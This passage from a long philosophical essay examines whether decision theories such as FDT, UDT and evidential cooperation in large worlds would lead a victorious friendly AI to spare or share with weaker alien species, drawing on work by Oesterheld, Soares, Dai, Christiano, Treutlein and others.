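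The reply seems only partly successful. It shows that agents with different values can share a decision theory. But a decision theory takes probabilities as inputs, and the crucial one here is the probability of the other agent's choice given one's own. Two evidential reasoners who estimate it differently can apply the same rule and reach opposite decisions.

In a weaker version of the objection, your choice has some link with strangers' choices but a much stronger one with those of agents who share your values. Chi and Aldred illustrate the effect with a toy model of a million agents, of whom 10,000 share your values and the rest want things to which you are indifferent. Each can defect by producing $1 worth of what it values, or cooperate by spreading $3 worth evenly over everyone's values. Your choice raises the chance of a matching choice by 0.002 for each agent with your values and by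 0.001 for each of the others. Cooperating then gains your values about $30 and defecting about $21. If the first figure rises to 0.003, three times the second, cooperating gains about $30.60 and defecting about $31, so defecting becomes the better choice.

The absolute strength of the links matters less. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents in the universe have no link with us. If a billion linked agents remain, and each is one percentage point more likely to cooperate when we do, then we should expect 10 million more of them to cooperate if we cooperate than if we don't. He denies that this is a gamble on a tiny chance of an enormous reward, and compares it to a box of a million balls, each with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being blue. The box almost certainly contains many blue balls, even though any given ball is probably not blue.

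The comparison holds only if the links are mostly independent. If they all depend on a single question, such as whether different programs can ever be linked in the way FDT requires, there might be a 1% chance that a billion agents' choices are linked to our AI's and a 99% chance that none are. The expected number of linked agents is still 10 million, but the most likely result is that our AI gives up a planet and no other agent makes a corresponding choice.

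Correlations could also be negative, so that our AI's mercy made mercy elsewhere less likely. Oesterheld asks what we would infer if we thought that 0.1% of the evolved agents who had considered ECL cooperated, and then learned that a randomly chosen member of this group had cooperated. Most people would raise their estimate slightly, but someone who believed in negative correlations would have to lower it. A few eccentric agents may reason as we do and then do the opposite, but there is no obvious reason why evolution would produce many of them.

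An agent also could not gain by committing to do the opposite of what the others do, in the hope of ensuring that they cooperate while it defects. If its choices were not already linked to theirs, the commitment would not affect what they chose. If they were already linked, the others would probably try the same trick.

Oesterheld adds a mathematical limit. Write 1 for an agent who cooperates and 0 for one who doesn't. The covariance of two agents measures how far their choices go together. It is at most 1/4, for two agents who always match and are equally likely to do either, and at least −1/4, for two who always differ. The variance of the total number of cooperators among *n* agents cannot be negative, and each agent's own variance is at most 1/4, so

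$$0\le \frac{n}{4}+n(n-1)\,\overline{C},\quad\text{which gives}\quad \overline{C}\ge-\frac{1}{4(n-1)},$$

where *C̄* is the average covariance over all pairs. The positive limit stays at 1/4 however many agents there are, while the negative one shrinks towards zero. If A always differs from B, and B always differs from C, then A and C must match. Oesterheld suggests that it is therefore prudent to assume that positive links dominate, though he is unsure whether the argument works.

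The lower limit on average covariance is less reassuring when there are two species. Suppose that half of all AIs are human-built and half are alien, and that all the AIs in each half make the same choice, which is always the opposite of the other half's. The average covariance is then exactly at its lower limit, because the matches within each half almost cancel the mismatches between them. Yet *r* between the halves is −1, so if our AI shows mercy, the alien AIs will show none. Nobody has given a reason to expect such a universe, but the mathematics doesn't exclude it, so the case against negative correlation rests on how strange such a correlation would be.

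### When do two programs compute the same function?

For a functional reasoner, all these estimates depend on logical counterfactuals. Suppose our AI's procedure in fact returns "spare". To evaluate the alternative, the AI must work out what would be true if the same procedure, given the same input, returned "take". That is logically impossible, just as it is impossible for 7 + 5 to be 13. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the supposition implies both that the alien AI spares and that it doesn't. FDT needs a rule for changing some mathematical facts while holding others fixed, and no such rule is generally accepted.

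If two AIs are exact copies, the same program runs in both places, and any sensible rule would change both outputs together. Programs with different code can also compute the same function. Two sorting programs may compare the items on a list in different orders and always return the same sorted list, so a difference in architecture does not by itself break the link. But two AIs from different planets would give different outputs for some inputs, so they would not compute the same function. FDT therefore needs a looser standard than computing the same function, but it cannot require only that the AIs give the same answer about sparing aliens, because any two programs that both happened to answer "spare" would then qualify.

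The calculators on opposite sides of the universe seem to show that systems that have never interacted can meet such a standard. They agree because arithmetic has right answers and somebody built each one to find them. If there is also one right answer about how to treat weaker species for the sake of a correlation, the choices of two well-built AIs could depend on it in the same way. Most of FDT's reach would then depend on the convergence argument. If the answer instead depends on how a given AI happens to reason, the comparison with calculators fails.

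The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours, except that it displays a minus sign exactly when ours does not. It may be computing the negative of each answer, or a minus sign may mark positive numbers in that country, so that the calculator does the same sums as ours in a different notation. The physical facts are the same either way, so MacAskill concludes that whether the two run the same algorithm depends on our interpretation, and that FDT's advice does too.

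A defender of FDT can answer that the label doesn't matter, because anyone who knows how the displays are related can work out one result from the other, and this dependence should guide a choice. The answer works well for calculators, whose displays correspond in a simple and regular way, but it helps less with AIs. Our AI's "spare" might correspond to the alien AI's "spare", or to its "do what our makers' traditions require", which could mean taking the planet. Somebody has to choose a translation before working out *r*.

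MacAskill also objects that FDT draws a sharp line through a gradual series. In one version of Newcomb's problem, a bodily trait makes people take one box and also, through a blind physical process, leads to the million being there. FDT treats this like the smoking lesion and recommends taking both boxes. But the process could become more elaborate in small steps until it amounts to a predictor who models the agent. At some step FDT must switch to recommending one box, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much. Yudkowsky and Soares's view that dependence can be partial suggests a reply, since the strength of the dependence could rise smoothly along the series. The recommendation would still switch at some point, but only where the two options were almost equally good, as happens in any theory that weighs advantages against disadvantages. But this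 reply needs a measure of partial dependence, and we have none for two AIs that are partly alike.

Schwarz's review describes a case that raises the same problem. Someone is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make his life miserable. He believes that his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. Had FDT recommended against children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children, and he ends up worse off than a causal reasoner, who stays childless and happy. Defenders of FDT can accept this result because a person who values existing so highly gets what he wants most. They can also reply that a real father and son would hardly ever compute the same function. The second reply is more natural, but if a father and son who follow the same theory and face the same choice are not alike enough,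 it is hard to see how AIs from two planets could be.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper 2020) answers the complaint that FDT requires reasoning about what would follow from something impossible. A good decision procedure is deterministic, so it could not have chosen any option other than the one it chooses. Comparing options under any theory therefore means considering something that cannot happen. Under causal decision theory, an agent supposes that it acts differently while an accurate forecast of its act stays the same, which makes no more literal sense. Topper would judge the theories by how much utility agents gain by following them. This is a fair defence against causal theorists, but a gap remains, because people have plenty of experience of what follows when they act differently and none of what an alien AI would do if a computation had a different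 output.

### Rules that use a degree of similarity

An agent's best choice is easy to calculate once the degree of similarity is given. Topper considers an opponent whose decisions are 80% correlated with the agent's, so an FDT agent expects her opponent to make the same choice as she does with probability 0.8. Topper's evolutionary game gives each player 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player gets 1. With those payoffs, cooperating is worth 5.8 and defecting 5.2, so she cooperates, but she would defect if the correlation were below 75%.

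Fischer and Avrashi, in *Identifying optimal decision-making strategies and determining effective messaging*, apply the same arithmetic to meetings with aliens. The two psychologists published their study in an astrobiology journal in 2024 to advise people who want to send messages into space. They call their approach the theory of subjective expected relative similarity. A player estimates *p*ₛ, the chance that the other will make the same choice as she does, and cooperates if

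$$p_s>\frac{T-S}{T-S+R-P}.$$

*R* is what each player gets if both cooperate, and *P* is what each gets if both defect. *T* is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and *S* is the payoff for cooperating against a defector. Topper's payoffs give a threshold of 9/12, the same 75%. For two AIs with *b* = 10 and *c* = 1, the threshold is 0.55. If the chance of a match is the same whichever option our AI takes, then *r* equals 2*p*ₛ − 1, and the rule is *rb* > *c* in another form. The rule doesn't work for an alien AI that will almost certainly spare no matter what ours does, because the chance of a match is high if our AI spares and low if it doesn't.

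Fischer and Avrashi simulated 100,000 two-player games with two options each, drawing every payoff at random from the whole numbers between 0 and 100. Humans and aliens each held one of eleven beliefs about their similarity, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For every game and each of the 121 combinations of beliefs, a program chose the better option for each side given that side's belief and recorded the humans' payoff. The best choice depended on similarity for both sides in about a quarter of the games, for only one side in about half, and for neither in the rest.

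Humans did best on average when they assumed a similarity of 0.5 and the aliens assumed 1. In 73% of the games, no other pair of beliefs gave the humans a higher payoff. Fischer and Avrashi advise sending signals that suggest complete similarity, such as plain, neutral images. They advise leaving out human goals, biology and achievements, which might reveal differences. Because a mistake could be catastrophic, they also recommend decision rules that guard against the worst outcome.

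These results give little support to the argument about AIs. A player who assumes a similarity of 0.5 treats the other's choice as a coin toss, unrelated to her own, so the best belief for the humans was in effect that *r* is zero. The program set the two sides' beliefs independently and did not make their minds more alike when the beliefs rose. It therefore showed that a side benefits from being thought similar, but not whether similar minds would in fact choose alike. An AI beyond all contact can't send reassuring images to gain that benefit.

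In Topper's evolutionary game, one third of the players always defect, one third always cooperate and one third follow FDT. Before choosing, each player sees a signal of the other's type that is right 90% of the time. If an FDT agent sees the FDT signal, there is a 90% chance that the other player also follows FDT, well above the 50% she needs for cooperation to be worthwhile with these payoffs. But if only 3% of the population followed FDT and the other two types were equally common, an FDT signal would come from an FDT agent only about 36% of the time, and she should defect even if every other FDT agent would cooperate with her. Two AIs out of contact have no such signal, so each would have to rely on its guess about how common its way of reasoning is.

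### Correlation among today's AI systems

Researchers have begun to measure how alike existing AI systems are, mainly because they worry that several might make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more alike between models from the same company or with the same architecture, but the larger and more accurate models made strongly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

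*A Dataset of Questions on Decision-Theoretic Reasoning in Newcomb-like Problems* (2024) tested models from several companies on puzzles closer to the choice the two AIs face, on which causal and evidential decision theorists disagree. The models' attitudes varied a good deal, but those that reasoned better about the puzzles tended to favour the evidential answers. This is some evidence that more capable systems converge on evidential answers, as the argument requires.

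It is weak evidence about superintelligences, and weaker still about alien ones. A model's answer to a puzzle may not match what it would do with a planet at stake. These models also all learned from human writing, much of it shared, including philosophers' work on Newcomb's problem. An alien AI would have learned from none of it. Similarity that comes from a common human source raises *s* but not *r*, so evidence that human-built systems think alike could count against sparing.

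## Why would an AI that has already won spare aliens who can give nothing back?

The case for mutual sparing relies on an alien AI somewhere that has people like us in its power. Suppose there is no such AI. Humans and an alien species lived in the same region of space, either could have built the first superintelligence there, and humans did. Our friendly AI controls the region, including the aliens' planet. Nobody built the friendly AI that would have served the aliens and ruled over us. The aliens have nothing to offer in return for mercy, and no AI elsewhere is making a matching choice about humans.

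This is a new problem only if the aliens did not win anywhere. If the universe branches, or is large enough to contain many such contests, alien AIs have won some of them, and our AI can return to estimating *r*.

### What the AI does with the news that it won

An AI that follows TDT may accept that the aliens' AI would have run much the same computation. But it also updates on seeing that it won, so it assigns zero probability to the history in which the aliens' AI won instead. Leaving the aliens a planet means giving up something its makers value, and humans would receive the matching gift only in the history it has ruled out. TDT therefore gives it no reason to share, and neither do causal and evidential decision theory.

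An updateless AI chooses the policy that looked best before it knew who had won, when both outcomes still had some probability. Under a policy of leaving the loser something, humans give up a little in the history where they win. If the alien AI's policy is linked to ours, the same policy also saves humans in the history where they lose. This is counterfactual mugging with a race in place of the coin flip. FDT agrees with the updateless AI, because its formula never uses an observation to exclude a world.

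*Another attempt to explain UDT* derives its verdict on counterfactual mugging from two assumptions in the puzzle, that the agent's decision logically affects both outcomes of the coin toss and that the outcomes have equal weight. We can't simply assume either in a race between species. The alien AI has to play Omega's part, so it would need to be updateless itself and to choose as ours does. We would also need to specify the odds of each outcome.

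### How much would the winner share?

The following example and its numbers are invented for illustration. The winner takes the whole region, worth 1, and leaves the loser a share *s*. Each side values resources by their square root, so the first part of the region matters much more to it than the last. If one side has a probability *p* of winning and both AIs would follow the same policy, the expected value for that side before the race is

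$$p\sqrt{1-s}+(1-p)\sqrt{s}.$$

| Share left to the loser | Either side, at even odds | Favourite, with a 90% chance | Underdog, with a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.900 | 0.10 |
| 1.2% | 0.55 | 0.906 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.885 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.707 | 0.71 |

At even odds, both sides do best if the winner gives away half. At 90% odds, the favourite's preferred share is only about 1.2%, and it gains very little even from that. In general, the best share for a side with probability *p* is

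$$s^{*}=\frac{(1-p)^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}.$$

By the same formula, the underdog would want the winner to give away nearly 99%. Two updateless AIs could agree that the winner should share and still disagree widely about how much. Both would do better under a rule that gave the favourite 90% of the region and the underdog 10%, whoever won. That rule is worth about 0.95 to the favourite and 0.32 to the underdog. But if the underdog won, its AI would have to hand over 90% of the region to a species that could not force it to.

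Sharing helps in this example mainly because value is the square root of resources. If value were proportional to resources, each side's expected value at even odds would be 0.50 whatever the share, so sharing would gain nothing, and a side with better than even odds would lose by it. Makers who want long and comfortable lives for a fixed number of people would get most of what they want from a small part of a galaxy. But makers who want as many happy people as possible might value every extra star about as much as the last one, in which case their AI would keep everything.

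The example also assumes a perfect link between the two policies. Suppose the odds are even, but there is only a 10% chance that the alien AI's share would have followed ours, and otherwise its share would not have depended on ours. The best share then falls from half to about 1%.

Still, sparing a species takes very few resources. If our side's chance of winning was 99.9% and the link is perfect, our side would prefer to give the other species about a millionth of the resources, which is 100,000 stars in a galaxy of 100 billion. This result comes from the square root, which makes the first small share of resources extremely valuable. That fairly describes the difference between having a home planet and being extinct. But it also means that the formula recommends sharing something with any species that had even a tiny chance of winning, and a different curve might not.

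### Are helpless aliens like a rock marked "cooperate"?

Soares thinks that many people who know about these theories wrongly conclude from them that agents who follow them are good-natured towards one another. A predictor in Newcomb's problem needs to be right only a little more than 50.05% of the time to make it worth leaving the $1,000 behind, but her action must depend at least slightly on what the agent will do. The action of a rock with "cooperate" written on it doesn't depend on this at all, just like that of the machine with the jammed lever, so an agent who meets such a rock in a prisoner's dilemma defects.

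Soares allows one exception. Suppose that 10% of the players an agent might meet are rocks, and the other 90% cooperate only with players who would cooperate both with them and with a rock. With the payoffs from Topper's evolutionary game, an agent who cooperates with everyone gets 7 every time. If she exploits the rocks, she gets 10 from each of them but only 4 from everyone else, an average of 4.6, so she should cooperate with rocks. With these payoffs, the same is true whenever more than half of the players refuse to cooperate with those who exploit rocks. Soares would weight the players by how much they have to offer, so a few rich ones could outweigh many poor ones. He doubts that the universe is full of minds who punish others for exploiting rocks.

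If an alien species has never heard of our AI, nothing it does depends on how our AI decides. But the updateless argument concerns what the aliens' own AI would have done if it had won. If the alien AI would have destroyed us whatever our AI's policy was, our AI gains nothing by sharing. It also gains nothing if the alien AI would have been generous to us regardless, perhaps because its makers value all intelligent life.

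The argument protects only aliens whose AI would have shared for the same reasons as ours. So it gives a friendly AI no reason to spare the species that would have treated us best, and the AI will spare them only if its makers care about them for some other reason. This is an uncomfortable result for anyone who hoped decision theory would lead to something like the golden rule.

Soares's exception could protect some aliens who can give nothing back. An alien AI might have based what it left for humans on how a human-built AI would treat a species that posed no threat and could never have given anything in return. If most of the AIs that could have beaten ours, weighted by how much they could have given us, would have decided this way, our AI has a reason to be kind to such species. Nobody has shown that they would. The condition is also hard to meet if those AIs hold back only for their own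 makers' sake, because such an AI gains nothing by punishing cruelty to a third party unless the punishment changes how others treat its makers.

### How far back should the AI refuse to update?

An updateless AI chooses what to do without taking into account that it won. It could also disregard other things it knows, and the aliens' chances of being spared depend on how much it disregards.

| What the AI sets aside | What it then compares | What it leaves the aliens |
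|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Outcomes in the actual history | Nothing |
| Its observation that its makers won | Histories in which either species wins | A share that depends on the odds |
| Its calculations about who was bound to win, as well | Histories that it knows to be impossible, too | A share even for aliens who never had a chance |
| Its own values, as well | Outcomes for every agent it might have been | Possibly as much as its own makers get |

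Calculation matters too, because one version of the mugging replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto 2024), Omega bets on whether the trillionth digit of pi is even or odd. An agent who hasn't worked out the digit would like to be someone who pays. Once she has worked it out, she knows that the other outcome was never possible. She therefore has a reason not to let this knowledge affect her choice, although it might be useful to her in other situations. Soto concludes that every agent has to trade off the benefits of learning against those of keeping to a policy it chose in ignorance.

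The race between species may be more like a digit that can be calculated than a coin toss. A superintelligence might be able to calculate from the early chemistry of the two planets that the aliens were always going to come second. If it takes this result into account, it gives the aliens no chance of winning and therefore no share. If it ignores the result, it gives up resources because of an alien victory that could not have happened.

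Yudkowsky, replying to Soto, denied that updateless agents avoid information. On his account, such an agent learns everything it can and reacts to each discovery as its past self would have wanted, so knowledge can't hurt it except in odd cases where someone punishes it for knowing. Soto agreed that an updateless agent need not stay ignorant, but he worries that it must use its starting beliefs to decide in advance which of its actions may depend on which discoveries. It can't first learn everything and then choose what to use, because that choice would already depend on what it had learned. Agents with different starting beliefs will make this decision differently. Yudkowsky's reply addresses whether agents avoid information, but it doesn't show that two AIs would choose matching policies, which the aliens' share depends on.

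A commenter on Soto's essay suggested that the AI should always update on what it calculates and never on what it observes. It would have no reason to avoid thinking clearly, though it would lose out in bets about digits of pi. Soto objected that philosophers have long doubted whether anyone can separate the two kinds of knowledge cleanly, and that other agents might not adopt the same rule. The suggestion is fairly attractive when applied to the race. The AI would work out who wins from each possible starting point, but it would keep its original weights over the starting points, since it knows which one was real only by observation. The aliens would get a share if their species wins from a reasonable proportion of those starting points.

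The proposal that goes furthest is for an agent to set aside its own values. A commenter suggested this after Dai had argued that TDT agents would exploit one another if they could do so without bad consequences for themselves, and that holding back for fear of what correlated agents might do is not the same as caring about each other. The commenter imagined an agent who has just woken up and has not yet looked at the world or at her own utility function, which is in a sealed envelope in front of her. At this moment she can commit to cooperating with everyone who ever wakes up in the same position. If she later finds another such agent asleep and could kill him to steal five dollars, her commitment stops her. An AI that reasoned like this would protect aliens whatever its makers thought of them. However, it would be acting on an average of everybody's values, while a friendly AI is supposed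 to act on the considered values of its makers.

Dai, who proposed UDT, has become less sure of it. In 2023 he wrote that UDT had turned one major open problem in decision theory into many, that as far as he knew nobody had definitively solved any of them, and that he was not sure UDT was even on the right track. Two of the seven open problems he listed bear directly on the AI that has already won.

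The first concerns values that refer to the agent itself, such as wanting good things for "me", whoever I turn out to be. UDT doesn't accommodate them, because it assumes that the agent ranks whole worlds and not its own position within a world. A friendly AI's values could be of either kind. If its goal is the good of humans, it will want humans to get something in the history where they lose. If its goal is the good of whoever built it, and it ignores what it has learned about who that was, then its builders win in both histories, and the best policy is for the winner to keep everything. So two AIs could treat humans identically in every situation they actually meet, yet treat conquered aliens in opposite ways.

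His second problem is free riding. Suppose a large population is 90% updateless agents and 10% causal reasoners. They meet in random pairs to play Topper's game once, and nobody can tell which type another player is. The updateless agents cooperate, since most of the players they meet will do the same, and they average 6.4. The causal reasoners defect and average 9.4. In the race between species, the causal reasoner is an AI that keeps everything if it wins. If an updateless alien AI had won instead and couldn't tell the difference, it would have given the causal AI's makers a share. So a civilisation would have some reason to give its AI the causal theory.

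One reply is that an agent always benefits when others wrongly believe its choice is linked to theirs, so the case shows nothing special about updatelessness. Dai answered that nobody in his example is deceived, because everyone knows that some agents are causal reasoners. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, disagreed with him more broadly. She accepts that the problems are open but thinks recent work supports most of UDT's recommendations, even if none of the older formal versions is right. During the exchange, she also withdrew some of her claims about how her own agents would bargain, so this work looks more like a research programme than a solution.

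Soto thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligences will arrive at the same degree of updatelessness, or be able to reason from behind roughly the same veil of ignorance. More intelligence might not help, because each AI's opponents also become more intelligent. He compares the task to beating a copy of yourself at Go. He also describes a commitment race, in which each side tries to bind itself to a tough bargaining position before it learns anything that might make it concede. An AI that committed early might fix the loser's share at almost nothing, based on a few seconds' thought about aliens it knew nothing about.

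It's also unclear why an AI would be updateless about a race that was over before anyone switched it on. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* gives a less strange reading of these theories, as advice to cooperate with one's past self, and presents this reading as leaving their recommendations unchanged. A person who pays Omega cooperates with an earlier self who did not know how the coin would land. An AI that has known since its first moment that humans built it has no such earlier self. Its makers do, because people today don't know whether another species will reach their part of the galaxy first. If they would want to commit to sharing on condition that others do the same, a friendly AI might honour that commitment for them. The AI would then share because of its makers' considered values, and its own decision theory would matter much less.

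### Christiano's handover to a simulated civilisation

Christiano has described a case in which humans have all the power. In 2018 he asked which AIs that do not share our values would still be good successors to humanity. He counted an AI as a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than take a gamble with a 90% chance of a friendly AI and a 10% chance of extinction. He began with the golden rule. Humans have power over any AI they might build because they got here first, much as they might have power over a weaker alien species. If building a friendly AI is very risky, a good cosmic citizen might prefer to let somebody else have the universe.

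Christiano's example is a deliberately impractical way to build an AI. Humans simulate a planet like Earth and keep restarting it until evolution produces a civilisation. When the inhabitants are slightly less advanced than we are, humans show them the real world and hand over control. Because these people run on computers, they might think a thousand times faster than we do. They would be safe from ecological disaster, and they would find it easier to build a friendly AI because they would not be much slower than it. If every civilisation did this, each would lose its own planet and gain a new one inside another species' project. Christiano thinks this exchange would be much better for everyone than each facing a 10% risk of extinction.

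Humans can examine the people they have simulated and hand over control only to those who would do the same for others. Otherwise, some civilisations would keep their own planet and accept another as well, so resources would pass from generous civilisations to selfish ones. With this selection, the generous civilisations trade places among themselves, and the rest are left out of the exchange. If only one civilisation in ten qualifies, humans have to run the simulation about ten times to find one. They could avoid simulating each civilisation in full up to the moment of its decision by watching many individuals and smaller groups make similar choices. Christiano suggests that someone could predict what the modern world would do without ever simulating a population of more than 100,000.

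The test also meets Soares's requirement, because the simulated people's fate depends on what they would do. An AI that had conquered an alien planet could apply a similar test, studying the inhabitants to learn whether an AI they built would have shared with us. It would be in a much better position to do this than two AIs on opposite sides of the universe, because it could examine the aliens directly.

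Christiano thinks the plan makes sense under UDT, and that even a causal reasoner should find it attractive. Humans can't be sure they are the ones running the simulation. They may be inside someone else's, being tested for kindness, and would then get out by trying to hand over control. This works only if the people outside can judge intentions accurately, nobody can fake kindness, and the simulated history is convincing enough to fool those who live in it. He called the idea completely insane, and thought humans should still much prefer to build a friendly AI, because that would give them time to think before doing anything irreversible. An AI that has already won can likewise leave the aliens' planet alone while it works out whether to share.

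One commenter pointed out that the test must go deeper than Christiano's description suggests. Handing control to a civilisation that would give it to just anybody is no better than handing it to a random civilisation. Humans need a successor that checks whether its own successor checks, and so on. The commenter pictured civilisations as nodes in a network. Each has some probability of passing control to each of the others, and some probability of stopping the process by going extinct, building a friendly AI or preventing dangerous AI in some other way. The aim is to pass control so that it usually ends up somewhere good.

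The commenter tentatively suggested finding a group of civilisations that pass control mainly to one another when they fail to build a friendly AI. Enough of them must have some chance of succeeding, and others must be able to recognise a member without simulating it in detail. Suppose, using invented numbers, each member has a 20% chance of building a friendly AI, a 10% chance of going extinct and a 70% chance of passing control to another member. Control then ends up with a friendly AI two thirds of the time. If one handover in ten goes by mistake to an outsider with only a 10% chance of ending well, the figure drops to about 56%. If no member can ever build a friendly AI, control passes from member to member until one goes extinct.

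Recognising members is the hard part. A civilisation can simulate only civilisations that use less computing power than it does, and those can simulate only still smaller ones, so relying on perfect simulation would pass control down to ever smaller civilisations. Humans would therefore have to predict what the aliens would do in a situation that humans couldn't fully reproduce. The commenter thought this might be about as hard as building a friendly AI. Christiano was more optimistic, because anyone able to rerun evolution could put the aliens through a huge range of conditions, show them fake results of the experiments they would have run, and recruit some of them to explain how the others made decisions. Another commenter worried that the aliens might build an AI of their own before humans had finished testing them.

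Dai raised a different objection, which also applies to the AI that won. Someone who values aliens for their own sake and also follows UDT may count the same intuition twice and so be too generous. Christiano replied that his feeling for the golden rule came before any division between values and decision theory. If decision theory explained that feeling, he would take it as weaker evidence that he valued aliens for their own sake. A friendly AI working out its makers' considered values would have to make the same correction. If people want to spare weaker species mainly because they would want the same treatment if they were the weaker ones, the AI should not count that wish as concern for the aliens and then add an updateless reason for sharing.

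## What would distant civilisations do for one another, and on what terms?

A friendly AI could leave weaker aliens alone in the hope that alien AIs do likewise. For the same reason, it could also arrange part of its own region to suit the values of civilisations it will never meet. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal that agents in a very large universe should give weight to one another's values in this way. Its supporters claim that each participant would then do better, by its own values, than if everyone served only their own.

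Oesterheld imagines a civilisation that cares only about preventing involuntary suffering and has nearly eliminated it from its region. It could prevent a little more, which is worth 1 to it, or build a happy society with plenty of art and science, which is worth 100 to civilisations that value such things. Elsewhere, a civilisation that cares about art has filled its region with interesting things but has done nothing about the suffering there, which it could now relieve with little effort. Each has run out of easy ways to serve its own values but still has easy ways to serve the other's, so if their choices are linked, both gain by switching.

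Nothing passes between the two regions. The suffering reducers gain only because there is less suffering in a place they can't see, so the exchange is worthless to them unless they care about such places.

### Ten civilisations and one compromise

In the LessWrong forum post *Babyeater's dilemma*, Giles worked through a case with ten value systems. Humanity has worked out what it values and how best to achieve it. It has learned from simulations of alien worlds that a civilisation that reaches this stage is equally likely to have any of the ten. Each value system has a best policy, which scores 10 by its own standard and 1 by each of the other nine. A compromise policy scores 3 by all ten. Suppose the universe contains ten worlds, one for each value system. Giles calculated the first two totals below, and the other two follow from the same scores.

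| | Humanity's score from its own world | Its score from the other nine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every world follows its own best policy | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Every world compromises | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Only humanity compromises | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Every world but humanity's compromises | 10 | 27 | 37 |

Humanity scores 7 more by following its own best policy than by compromising, whatever the other worlds do. But all ten worlds do better if everyone compromises than if nobody does, so this is a ten-player prisoner's dilemma.

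The totals depend on some strong assumptions. Giles supposed that the civilisations care as much about distant aliens as about their own species. Without that, the other nine worlds would add nothing to humanity's score, and humanity would choose 10 over 3. Giles also assumed that value is additive, meaning that what one planet contributes doesn't depend on what happens on the others, and that each civilisation's values are fixed and would not change on contact. If two of these civilisations met, Giles expected the stronger to try to conquer the weaker and impose its own values.

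The same payoffs determine how strong the link between worlds has to be. Compromising lowers humanity's score by 7, and each of the other nine worlds that also compromises raises it by 2. If humanity's choice changes each other world's chance of compromising by *r*, compromise is worthwhile when 18*r* > 7, so *r* has to exceed about 0.39. With very many worlds of each kind, the ratio of *r* to *s* has to exceed 0.39, where *s* is again the strength of humanity's link with worlds that share its values.

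The main objection in the comments was that a good compromise may not exist. There could be an enormous number of value systems, and one policy seems unlikely to achieve three tenths of the maximum for all of them. Some values are also directly opposed, such as maximising paperclips and minimising them. The reply was that a compromise doesn't need to score 3. If every world follows its own best policy, each value system gets an average of 1.9 per world, so a compromise that scores more than 1.9 for everyone is an improvement. With a thousand equally common value systems instead of ten, the average would be about 1.01. More variety lowers the score a compromise has to beat, but it also makes it harder for one policy to suit everybody.

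The same reply conceded that it was far from obvious that such a compromise exists in real life, but it gave some reason for hope, since evolved species may build their values out of similar social norms. Civilisations could also leave misaligned AIs out of the arrangement if they expected other civilisations to do the same. None of this helps two civilisations whose values are exactly opposed, because any outcome that is better for one is worse for the other.

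Another commenter doubted that evolution would produce such altruistic civilisations. Even if most are xenophobic, the rest can still cooperate, but the gains shrink as fewer take part.

### Whose values count, and how could an AI learn them?

In Oesterheld's general proposal, every participant acts on the same weighted sum of all the participants' utility functions, rather than on a ready-made compromise policy. In a simple version, *n* agents always make the same choice. Each can produce *g* for its own values or *h* for each of *k* participants picked at random. Each agent gets *g* if they all look after themselves and can expect *kh* if they all help others, since each of the *n* agents has a *k*/*n* chance of helping it. Helping is therefore better whenever *kh* > *g*. Agents give their own values no priority, and it makes no difference how many other agents in the universe refuse to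 cooperate.

An agent might accept this and still want to give its own values a little extra weight. Oesterheld replies with an example in which two agents each sometimes choose between taking *x* for themselves and giving the other slightly more than *x*. If both favour themselves, they miss these small gains and end up worse off over many such choices.

Not every value system can benefit from ECL. It can help someone who wants promises kept everywhere, but not someone who cares only about keeping her own. Oesterheld also imagines aliens who care only about their own species and could not exist under our laws of physics, so nobody here can help them. Another of his imagined civilisations wants only new mathematical knowledge, but is so good at mathematics that outsiders could hardly prove anything useful to it.

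Even when agents can help one another, they may have nothing to gain. Oesterheld imagines a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples, in separate universes with a hundred tons of steel each. Each ton the queen turns into staples leaves a ton less for paperclips, so they have no reason to trade. If production becomes more efficient as it grows, each ruler should make only the product they want. Agents gain from cooperating when a resource suits one goal better than another, when further effort towards a goal achieves less and less, or when one policy serves several goals, such as making a society both happy and virtuous.

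Participants can safely exclude agents who don't reason this way at all, because each participant knows the exclusion won't apply to itself. Any narrower rule would be like Dennis's exemption for himself, and would make others more likely to exclude us.

An AI would have to work out the values of civilisations it can't observe. Oesterheld suggests using evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution to predict what evolved species tend to care about. Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile. In his example, an AI with almost all of them but no notion of boredom might repeat one perfect experience forever. A similar mistake about aliens' values could make our AI's help worthless to them.

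Oesterheld thinks the danger is smaller here, because the AI doesn't have to satisfy any particular species. If existing value systems fill a continuous region of the possible ones, a guess that misses one civilisation's values will probably match another's. But if they form small clusters with gaps between them, a near miss helps nobody. On Earth, for example, many people follow the Bible or the Quran, but few follow a mixture. Oesterheld thinks such gaps are partly accidents of history, and that a large enough universe would fill them.

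### When do different kinds of civilisation gain from trade?

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, turned the proposal into a formal bargaining problem. Each player is a civilisation in a region of the universe with no causal contact with the others. Its type consists of its values and what it can do for each kind of value. A player knows its own type but can only assign probabilities to the types of the others. Treutlein mostly assumes additive value, as Giles did. Under this assumption, when there are many players, almost everything that matters to a civilisation happens in other regions.

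Suppose that all players are considering a switch from their own best policies to some compromise. A civilisation of type *t* gains from the switch when

$$\sum_{t'\neq t}p(t'\mid t)\,G_{t'}>p(t\mid t)\,L.$$

- *p*(*t*′ | *t*) is the probability that a civilisation of type *t* gives to any other civilisation's being of type *t*′.
- *G* is what type *t* gains when a civilisation of type *t*′ compromises.
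- *L* is what type *t* loses when a civilisation of its own type compromises.

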